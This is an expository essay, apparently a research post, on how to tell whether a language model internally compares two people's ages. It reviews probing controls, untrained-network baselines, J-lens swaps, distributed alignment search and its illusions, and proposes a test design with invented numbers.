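Marks took statements about the locations of cities, some with the word "not", and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B then predicted with near-perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" was true (their XOR). When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read the two separate features, but they did no better on the XOR than the 75% that a probe can get by detecting whether at least one feature is present. Training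 therefore seems to make the XOR readable, although the model has no obvious use for it.

Others in the discussion had less success. One participant used product reviews and a different model, and got above 90% for the separate features but at most 75% for the XOR. Another reported that accuracy on a small model, Pythia-70m, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. The original data also had only about 2,400 training statements for a residual stream of 5,120 coordinates. A linear probe can usually fit any labels under those conditions, so only its accuracy on the test statements counts as evidence.

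One proposed explanation is interference. If the same attention heads help to carry two features, the activation for "Alice" will differ slightly when "not" is also present, and a probe can pick up the difference. *Compressed Computation* (2025) gives some evidence that products of features, such as XOR, are less prominent than ordinary features. In its toy model both were linearly decodable, but the largest weight in the readout was about 13 for the XOR and 4 for the plain feature. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it would tend to favour the plain feature when both fit the labels.

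A useful control is to train the same kind of probe on an arbitrary product, such as s multiplied by whether the text mentions rain. If the probe predicts this product as well as it predicts who is older, its success on age is not evidence that the model compared the two people.

### Which controls rule out which explanations

Several controls can narrow down what a successful probe means. None of them excludes subtraction by the probe.

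| Control | What it tests for | What it leaves open besides subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Random but fixed ages for the same people | Memorised scores for names | Fame and other cues |
| Untrained network and raw text | Information already present in the input or the architecture | Facts recalled for some other purpose |
| Held-out people | Scores for particular people | Fame, typical names for an age group |
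| Invented people with birth years in the prompt | Recall, fame | Order of mention |
| Balanced order, fame and age gap | Those three cues | Cues nobody has measured |

The control in the first row is a control task, a method Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced for grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept it the same in every sentence, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. Such a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. A probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

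On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network used as a probe got 97.3% of the real labels right, but also 92.8% of the random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. A bilinear probe had to identify a relation between words by finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. It got 89.0% right and 82.4% in the random version, a selectivity of 6.6 points, which is lower than the linear probe's selectivity on labels.

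To check a probe for age, we would give each of the 100 people a fixed, random birth year and label all the pairs accordingly. If the probe also does well on this invented order, it is learning a score for each name. Shuffling the pair labels is a more common control, used in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed for whether two countries share a border. Shuffling would miss the problem here because the age labels would no longer follow any order, so one score per person couldn't predict new pairs. Selectivity would look high even if the real probe had used only names.

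*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example of a control designed for a specific shortcut. Its probes predicted whether patching in activations from a written chain of reasoning would lead a model to the right answer. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. We could do the same with age by shuffling labels only among prompts that name the more famous person first, and separately among the rest.

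*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that random labels can be unrelated to the activations. Activations do identify words, so some of the control accuracy may reflect the model rather than the probe. The paper's own method got 74% of the random labels right, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Even when selectivity is high, which Barez and colleagues would take to mean that the activation encodes a property, the activation may encode only the two birth years from which the property follows.

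### What an untrained network already contains

A probe can also succeed because the prompt itself makes the answer easy to read. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. The networks read and wrote numbers in base 8. Probes then tried to recover several quantities from the trained network, from an untrained copy with random weights, and from the input digits alone:

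| Probe reads from | Remainder of n after division by 16 | First digit of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Input digits | 100% | 61% |
| Untrained network | 100% | 85% |
| Network early in training | 100% | 94% |
| Network late in training | 100% | 99.5% |

The remainder depends only on the last two digits, so a perfect score on it is not evidence of learning. The first digit of the result depends on several input digits, and training improved the score on it. But the untrained network's 85% would look impressive without the other rows for comparison, and the score reached 94% long before the network could solve new problems reliably.

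Darade and Thorat used the same two baselines. Predicting from the raw values of N, B and D gave an R² of only 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the quotient, so the network made both easier to read. However, much of this improvement was already present in the untrained networks. For the quotient, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained networks' score and a perfect score at any layer.

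The input baseline is especially demanding when the prompt contains invented people and their birth years. A four-digit year is a weighted sum of its digits (with weights 1000, 100, 10 and 1), so a linear probe on the digits alone gets every comparison right without any network. Invented people are still useful because the same name can have a different birth year in every text, so names and fame don't help predict the answer. But this design makes subtraction easier, and a perfect probe score at a token with access to both years would be unremarkable.

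### Do models compare the numbers they know?

The controls for fame and order of mention matter because models themselves use such cues. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer. The questions covered ten attributes, including the heights of buildings and the populations of cities, but not birth years. The researchers also asked for each number separately to check whether a model's choice agreed with the numbers it gave.

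The models often did not work out the comparison. Picking the entity to which a model gave the higher number would have been consistently more accurate than using the model's actual choices. The smallest models were barely better than chance at comparing, and Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but compared less accurately.

The researchers tested whether the model's choices were influenced by which entity came first, which was more popular, and which had a name that tends to occur near words like "longest". Popular things are often large, so a model that relies on such cues can appear to know the answer. They therefore selected questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the other cues and of whether the model's own numbers were right. For each factor they then calculated a risk ratio, which is the accuracy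 when the factor favours the right answer divided by the accuracy when it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means the factor has no effect.

Order of mention was the strongest cue in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position the model preferred. That ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and slightly lower for association with words like "longest". For the model's own numbers, the ratio grew with model size and reached about 1.5 in the largest models. In the smallest models, a simple formula based only on the three cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did.

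The larger models also seemed better at choosing between the two strategies, relying on their numerical estimates more often when the values were far apart or the estimates were accurate. Having the Qwen3 models reason in writing before answering raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. In some of the written reasoning, though, the model appeared to reach an answer first and then give numbers to justify it.

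Lehmann and colleagues studied only outputs, so we don't know what happened inside the models. The trend with size suggests that today's best models rely less on cues such as order of mention and fame, but results from models of at most 32 billion parameters can't establish that. A probe can also pick up these cues if they correlate with age in its training data.

Tests should also balance the size of the age gap. If we draw two different birth years at random from one century, a probe that reads only the decade and guesses when the decades match is right about 95% of the time. Tests should therefore include many pairs like 1931 and 1932, where knowing the decade doesn't help.

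A stricter test changes the facts after the probe has been trained. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calls a feature weakly decodable if a probe works on new examples of the same kind, and strongly decodable if the probe still works, without retraining, when researchers change the inputs that determine the feature. For example, we could change only Ruth's birth year in the text, from 1931 to 1961. A probe that relied on her name, her fame or her place in the prompt would still predict that she is older than Omar, while one that subtracts the birth years would correctly switch to Omar.

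### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

If a model answers from shortcuts, a probe may identify the older person correctly where the model gets it wrong. This doesn't prove that the model computed the answer and then lost it on the way to the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose the model's score for "Omar" is always 0, while its score for "Ruth" is −1 when Ruth is older and −2 when she isn't. The model always answers "Omar", but who is older can still be read from the score for "Ruth". The information has reached the output scores, and the mistake comes from picking the highest one. Showing that information was lost would require comparing the probe with a second probe that reads all the output scores.

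A probe can also decode information well before a model settles on an answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, linear probes could read the carries in an arithmetic problem about equally well in two versions of a model with different post-training. But the answer the models would have given if stopped partway through their written reasoning changed considerably, and usually became reliably correct only near the end.

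### What a failed probe means

If a linear probe can't predict who is older, the information may still be in the model in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is present, whether it is linearly decodable, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it. A failed linear probe shows only that the information isn't linearly decodable.

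The best-known example comes from models trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that linear probes at first did badly at reading the state of the board, while small neural networks used as probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) reports that Neel Nanda later got a linear probe to work by labeling each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The early failure of linear probes therefore did not show that the model stored the board in a nonlinear way.

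The reason is the same as with Ruth and Omar. A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. Its colour is therefore a product of two features, and one of those features was easy to read from the model's activations, but the product was not. A probe that fails to find "Ruth is older" might succeed with "the person named first is older". Researchers should try both before reporting that a relational answer is missing.

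The probe may also be applied at the wrong token or layer. In Darade and Thorat's networks, B^D was easiest to read at the token for D after the first layer, and the final answer at an output token in the last layer.

A linear readout may also fail because the answer isn't prominent in the activation. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) studied affine maps that take a subject to one of its attributes. In the model OLMo-3-7B, such a map gave the same answer as the model for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They then measured how strongly the model tended to mention each answer after a neutral prompt such as "… is known for". Across 28 relations, this predicted the maps' success fairly well (rank correlation 0.74). So a linear readout's success seems to depend largely on what the model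 already associates with the subject. Ruth's activation can't contain "older" in this way, because whether she is older depends on the other person.

Finally, a probe may fail because it was trained on too few examples. Hewitt and Liang reduced their training data from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 and then 400. Probes for parts of speech remained accurate, but probes for which word depends on which became significantly worse. If the same holds for facts about people, a study that trains probes for birth years and for "who is older" on the same small dataset could find a gap in accuracy that more data would close.

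## How can one show that the answer is a step the model uses?

A lens can show a word that the model isn't using for its task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language is obvious but never named. For a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often whatever the model had to do with the text. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. This changed the model's answer from Spanish to French when they asked for the language, and from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

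The swap separated these tasks, which the readout alone would not have done. A swap could likewise show whether a model that answers "Lima" to our city prompt used "Ruth" as a step toward that answer. But the test is harder to interpret for comparisons than it was for spiders.

### The right name for the wrong reason

The city prompt, "The older of Ruth and Omar was born in the city of", contains both names, so a lens may show either one just because it appears in the prompt. The name prompt, "The older of Ruth and Omar is", has this problem too, and the selected name is also the output. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer", and swapping it for "Rugby" made the model say "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely next words in 88% of trials. A swap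 would probably turn "Ruth" into "Omar" on the name prompt just as easily, but that would only show that we can change which name the model says. It wouldn't show that the model had compared their ages.

The city prompt avoids this confusion, but it still names Ruth and Omar as the people being compared. "Spider" could safely be swapped for "ant" at every token position because neither word is in the prompt. Swapping Ruth and Omar at every position would exchange them in the statements about birth years and in the question as well as in the result, so even a perfect swap would only rename them. Omar would become the person born in Lima in 1931, the model would select him, and the answer would still be "Lima". The swap would seem to fail even though the model had used the selected entity.

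An incomplete swap can also mislead us in the other direction. Suppose the swap affects the names while the model looks up birth years, but not while it looks up the city. The model then treats Omar as the person born in 1931, selects him and answers "Paris". This is the answer we hoped for, but the swap produced it by changing an input to the comparison rather than by changing the result directly.

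| What the swap exchanges | City prompt | Name prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lima | Ruth |
| The names everywhere | Lima | Omar |
| The names in the question only | Lima | Ruth |
| Who has which birth year | Paris | Omar |
| The selected person only | Paris | Omar |

A third person makes it possible to distinguish a swap of the birth years from a swap of the selected person, which neither prompt can do. In the prompt "The older of Ruth and Lena was born in the city of", one can exchange Ruth with Omar, who is younger than both women. If Omar replaces Ruth in the comparison, the model selects Lena and answers "Oslo". If he replaces Ruth as the selected person, the model answers "Paris".

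### Repeat or switch?

One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues largely avoids these confusions. The prompt lists Sonnet 4.5's past choices between A and B, ending in A, and describes the latest outcome as making it either happy or sad. The model has to consider whether to repeat its previous choice or switch, then answer with a single letter. It answered "A" in the happy version and "B" in the sad one.

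The researchers read the J-lens at the prompt's final full stop, in layers between 38% and 79% of the way through the network. "Repeat" and "continuation" ranked high in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" ranked high in the sad one. Both versions of the prompt name both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strongly present. The researchers then replaced each version's strategy directions with the other's, and the happy prompt now produced "B" and the sad prompt "A".

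The readout can't be an echo of the instruction, which mentions both strategies in both versions, and it can't be the output, which is a letter. There is also little risk that the swap changes the inputs rather than the answer, since the text attaches no facts to "repeat" or "switch" that a swap could move from one to the other. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls this experiment particularly compelling. The reviewer sees no good reason for the full stop to represent the strategy if the model were only predicting the next token there, and has no good alternative explanation.

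The result shows that a lens can show which of two options in the prompt a model has settled on, which refutes one version of the claim that relational answers are hard to read. It is weaker evidence about comparisons. The model had to get from one cue, its mood, to a strategy, and happiness and carrying on often go together in ordinary text. The model can't link Ruth to "older" without also using Omar's birth year. The strategies are also kinds of operation, which lenses tend to show well, while Ruth and Omar are entities of the same kind with different facts attached.

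The previous choice was A in both versions, so "switch" always went together with "B". The experiment therefore can't show whether the model combines the strategy with its previous choice or treats "switch" as another way of saying "B". A series ending in B would test this, because "switch" should then lead to "A". The experiment also uses only one example, so it gives no success rate.

### Which swap takes effect first?

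Gurnee and colleagues swapped intermediates, such as "spider" for "ant", and answers, such as 8 for 6, over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, so the swap of "spider" for "ant" probably didn't change the answer through a trace of "6" in the direction for "ant".

This suggests that, for part of the network, the model represents the spider but not yet the number of legs. The comparison includes only trials in which the swap succeeded, so it shows when swaps work but doesn't measure how often they do.

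The timing also counts against the shortcut described earlier, in which a model adds up "French" and "capital" to get "Paris" without identifying the country. If the model used this shortcut, the reviewer would expect swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" to work about equally well.

We can't rule out this shortcut in Qwen 3.6 27B, where swapping the answer worked better throughout. The reviewer and two collaborators measured how much each swap raised the probability of the new correct answer, and the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

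Qwen may still use the intermediate step, even though swapping it had a weak effect. An answer swap acts directly on what the model is about to say, while an intermediate swap affects the output only through another lookup. The reviewer also expects errors in J-lens directions to matter more for interventions than for reading, because an imperfect direction moves only part of the concept and adds noise.

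Our example is easier to test than these questions in one respect, because the J-lens direction for "Omar" can't contain the fact that he was born in Paris. That fact appears only in our text, and the direction is an average over a thousand unrelated prompts. By contrast, the fact that Paris is in France is in the training data, so the directions for "Paris" and "France" may be related. Timing is still worth checking on the city prompt, where swapping the person should take effect before swapping the city. The check doesn't apply to the name prompt, because the selected person and the answer are the same word.

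### A date that a probe can read

The experiments so far swapped words that a lens had shown. Researchers can also remove what a probe has found and test whether the model still answers correctly. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) did this in *When and How Long?* with questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. To answer, a model has to subtract one date from another, which is also how one would find out who is older.

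At layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe recovered the day of the year with an R² of 0.98. The researchers then removed various sets of directions from that layer's activations. Gemma's accuracy before the removals was 42%.

| Directions removed | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The probe's | 0.6 |
| Four random ones | 0.04 |
| The four in which activations vary most | 18.5 |
| Four found by a search for directions that matter | 42 |

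With the last set removed, the model got nothing right. The accuracy of three other models, of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, also fell to between 0% and 6% without the four directions the search had found for them. Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe reads the date from directions the model doesn't compute with.

They also measured the angle between the probe's directions and those from the search. It was about 88°, which sounds like a striking separation but is what one would expect by chance. For two random sets of k directions in a space of d dimensions, the typical angle is about

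arccos √(k/d)

With k = 4 and d = 2,304, that is 87.6°. The angle therefore shows only that the probe came no closer to the other set than a random guess would, not that keeping the two apart serves a function in the model.

The probe's small effect is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have been using a copy of the value that the probe doesn't read. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of an activation that holds the same value y twice, as (y, y). If a probe reads the first coordinate and we set that coordinate to zero, a new probe can still read y from the second. In small networks trained to track things such as how deeply brackets are nested, Jiang removed the probe's direction and trained a new probe on the altered activations. The new probe was as accurate as the old one in every case reported.

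Jiang then removed one probe direction after another until, where possible, no linear probe did better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% when equally many random directions were removed. The models had therefore relied on the information, although removing a single direction had sometimes suggested otherwise. Jiang's tasks did not involve dates, so the same may not be true of Gemma. Fadnavis and colleagues also tried two more thorough erasure methods, each limited to four directions, and neither reduced accuracy. Training a new probe after each removal would show whether the dates were gone.

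The choice of layer may also matter. Fadnavis and colleagues intervened where the probe worked best. But in all the pretrained models Jiang studied, deleting the probe's direction did the most damage several layers before the layer where the variable was easiest to read.

### How distributed alignment search works

Fadnavis and colleagues call their search distributed alignment search (DAS), but they used it in an unusual way. The standard method tests whether a model follows a particular algorithm. In our example, the algorithm could be "select the older person, then look up that person's city". The steps are:

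1. Choose two prompts that differ in the value of interest. In the base prompt, Ruth is older and the answer is "Lima". In the source prompt, a different text makes Omar the older one and says he was born in Cairo.
2. Run the model on both and record the activations h_b and h_s at the same place.
3. Copy part of the source activation into the base run, h_b + P Pᵀ(h_s − h_b), where the columns of P are k directions at right angles to one another.
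4. Adjust P, but not the model, until the output is what the algorithm predicts. If only the selected person changes, the answer should be "Paris", because that is Omar's city in the base text.
5. Test the directions on new pairs of prompts. The share of pairs with the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

What the directions can mean depends on the choice of pairs. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* uses matched pairs to study carries in addition, which resemble comparison results because they depend on whether the digits in a column add up to at least ten. The two four-digit problems in each pair differed in the carry into one column but had the same preceding answer digit and the same carry out of that column, so swapping the carry should change exactly one digit. The researchers trained on 1,024 pairs and kept 64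 for the final test. The learned region still took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, so even matched pairs don't guarantee that the search will isolate a small, separate item.

Fadnavis and colleagues searched, without source prompts, for the four directions whose removal would most damage the model's answers. (Their main text says training minimises the loss on the correct answer, but they also call the search "ablation-maximising", and only that reading fits the results.) This search only has to make the model fail, whereas a standard search has to make it give a specific different answer.

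Removing the four directions seems to have taken more from the model than the dates. It raised the loss on the correct answer by 69, which makes that answer about 10³⁰ times less likely. If the model had lost only the dates and guessed evenly among 365 durations, its loss would be only about 5.9, the natural logarithm of 365. After the removal, none of its answers even began with a whole number.

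The model still answered all 80 addition and all 80 counting questions correctly, so the damage was not general. On questions about how many items remain after removing some, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 27.5%. Fadnavis and colleagues suggest that these questions and the date questions share a representation of numerical change. But they also report that the four directions line up best with words such as "January" and "February", and that related features at that layer respond to forms of "to be". Removing these directions may therefore have disrupted how the model reads the question, before any subtraction. As with swapped inputs, damage to a calculation's inputs looks like damage to the calculation itself.

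The study supports the warning that a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. It is much weaker evidence that the model calculates durations in the four directions the search found.

### When a part does more than the whole

Even with matched pairs, a search can find directions that the model doesn't normally use, but that still change its answer. Makelov and colleagues described one way this can happen in a 2024 paper. Jiang summarises it as a change that reaches the output through a dormant pathway, and an example with two coordinates is enough to show it.

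Suppose the first coordinate is 1 if Ruth is older and −1 if Omar is, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on every normal prompt, but if it were negative, later layers would favour "Paris". The base activation is (1, 0) and the source activation is (−1, 0). Copying the whole source activation has no effect on the answer, because the second coordinate stays at 0. Now copy only the part along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the two activations is (−2, 0), its part along that direction is (−1, −1), and the result is

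(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1)

The second coordinate is now negative, so the model favours "Paris". The search has combined a coordinate that contains the answer but doesn't affect the output with a normally empty one that does. This makes it look as if we had found the representation of the selected person that the model uses.

Wu and colleagues replied in the same year that sensible explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion, and that the reported cases resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The dispute is partly about what to call an illusion. Whichever side is right, it is useful to compare the effect of the learned part with the effect of copying the whole activation, since copying the whole activation involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) make this comparison in *Whose Effect Is It?*

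They prove that, for small changes, the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the answer in the opposite direction. In our example, the rest of the difference lies along (1, −1)/√2 and would raise the second coordinate by 1, which cancels the push towards "Paris".

This is common. On a benchmark called CausalGym, the typical DAS score was two to three times the score for copying the whole activation. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one learned direction just before the output changed the model's verdict on film reviews three times as much as replacing the entire review. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the goal of the search, from producing the largest possible effect to matching the effect of replacing the whole input. Most of the excess disappeared, which shows that much of it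 had come from the search rather than the network.

Sutter and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2025. DAS uses a linear map to relate the activation to the algorithm's variables, but they showed that researchers who allow any map, however complicated, can match practically any network to any algorithm. An activation usually contains enough information to identify the prompt, so a sufficiently flexible map could work out from it who is older, change that result, and find an activation that leads to the matching output. The map would then be doing the comparison, just as a probe can do the subtraction.

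Keeping the map linear, as DAS does, prevents the most extreme cases but doesn't remove the problem. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, and suggested that such a map may also "learn the task". A study that uses DAS on ages should therefore test the map on people and texts it was not trained on, repeat the search on an untrained network, and report the effect of copying the whole activation.

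J-lens swaps have an advantage here because their directions for "Ruth" and "Omar" come from general text. The directions may be noisy, but they aren't tuned to change answers about age.

### A test for Ruth and Omar

Before looking inside the model, we need to check that it correctly completes both "The older of Ruth and Omar was born in the city of" and the same prompt with "younger". *Temporal Token Matters*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, reports that language models can give inconsistent answers when a question asks whether one event came after another instead of before it. We should leave out of the main test any pair of people for whom the model gets either prompt wrong.

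Next comes the readout. At some layer and position after "Omar", we measure how much of each name's J-lens direction the activation contains. Suppose Ruth leads Omar by 1.0 under "older" and by 0.2 under "younger". These numbers are invented. Let p be Ruth's general prominence, which is the same in both prompts, and s the effect of being selected, which helps Ruth under "older" and Omar under "younger":

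p + s = 1.0
p − s = 0.2

So p is 0.6 and s is 0.4. Ruth also ranks higher under "younger", where Omar is the right choice, so taking the higher-ranked name would have misread that prompt. The selection is visible only in the change between the prompts.

Part of the 0.4 could have another cause. Perhaps "Ruth" sounds like an older person's name, so that the word "older" favours it regardless of the birth years. To find out, we exchange the two years in the text and measure again:

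| Text | Ruth's lead under "older" | Ruth's lead under "younger" |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth born in 1931, Omar in 1958 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ruth born in 1958, Omar in 1931 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the new text, Ruth is the right choice under "younger", and selection seems to contribute (0.8 − 0.4)/2 = 0.2. The average over the two texts is 0.3. The remaining 0.1 comes from the word "older" making the name "Ruth" more likely.

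A stable selection effect would not show that the model uses the answer, so the next step is to swap activations, but only at the positions after "Omar", from "was" to the final "of". Each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so a change there can't affect how the model represents the names, years and cities earlier in the prompt. The swap should begin at the layer where the selection effect first appears and end before "Lima" rises in the readout.

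A full J-lens swap would turn Ruth's lead of 1.0 into a deficit of 1.0, which neither prompt produces. The model answers the "younger" prompt correctly with Ruth still ahead by 0.2. A smaller change that lowers her lead by 0.8 is therefore worth trying first. If that changes the answer, we have less reason to suspect that the intervention overwhelmed the model.

The following results together would support an intermediate step:

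- The answer changes from "Lima" to "Paris" under "older", and from "Paris" to "Lima" under "younger".
- When the prompt compares Ruth and Lena, exchanging Ruth with Omar gives "Paris", not "Oslo".
- If the prompt asks for the older person's birth year instead of the city, the same swap changes "1931" to "1958".
- The swap works at earlier layers than a swap of "Lima" and "Paris".
- Equally strong changes along the directions for two unrelated names have no such effect.

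The third result matters because a swap that only inserted a city would not change the year. We should also try the swap on "Ruth was born in the city of", again applying it only after the name. If it doesn't produce "Paris" even there, we could conclude little from its failure on the comparison.

A failed swap could also mean that the model stores its choice as an ordering ID, such as "introduced first", rather than as a name. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2026) found that a model answering a question about a character's beliefs first retrieves an ordering ID for the right item and then retrieves the word itself.

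Copying whole activations from another prompt covers this case. The base text introduces Ruth of Lima, Lena of Oslo and Omar of Paris, in that order. We write a source text with new years and cities in which Omar is older than Ruth, comes second and was born in Cairo. Its question names Omar before Ruth, so that "Paris" can't simply mean "the person named second in the question". We then copy the activation at the last token into the base run, one layer at a time:

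| Answer after copying | What the activation probably carried |
|---|---|
| Paris | The selected person, Omar |
| Oslo | A place in the text, "introduced second" |
| Cairo | The finished answer |
| Lima | Nothing that changes the choice, or a place in the question |

If "Paris" or "Oslo" appeared at some layers and "Cairo" appeared at later ones, that would mean the model chooses a person before it retrieves the city.
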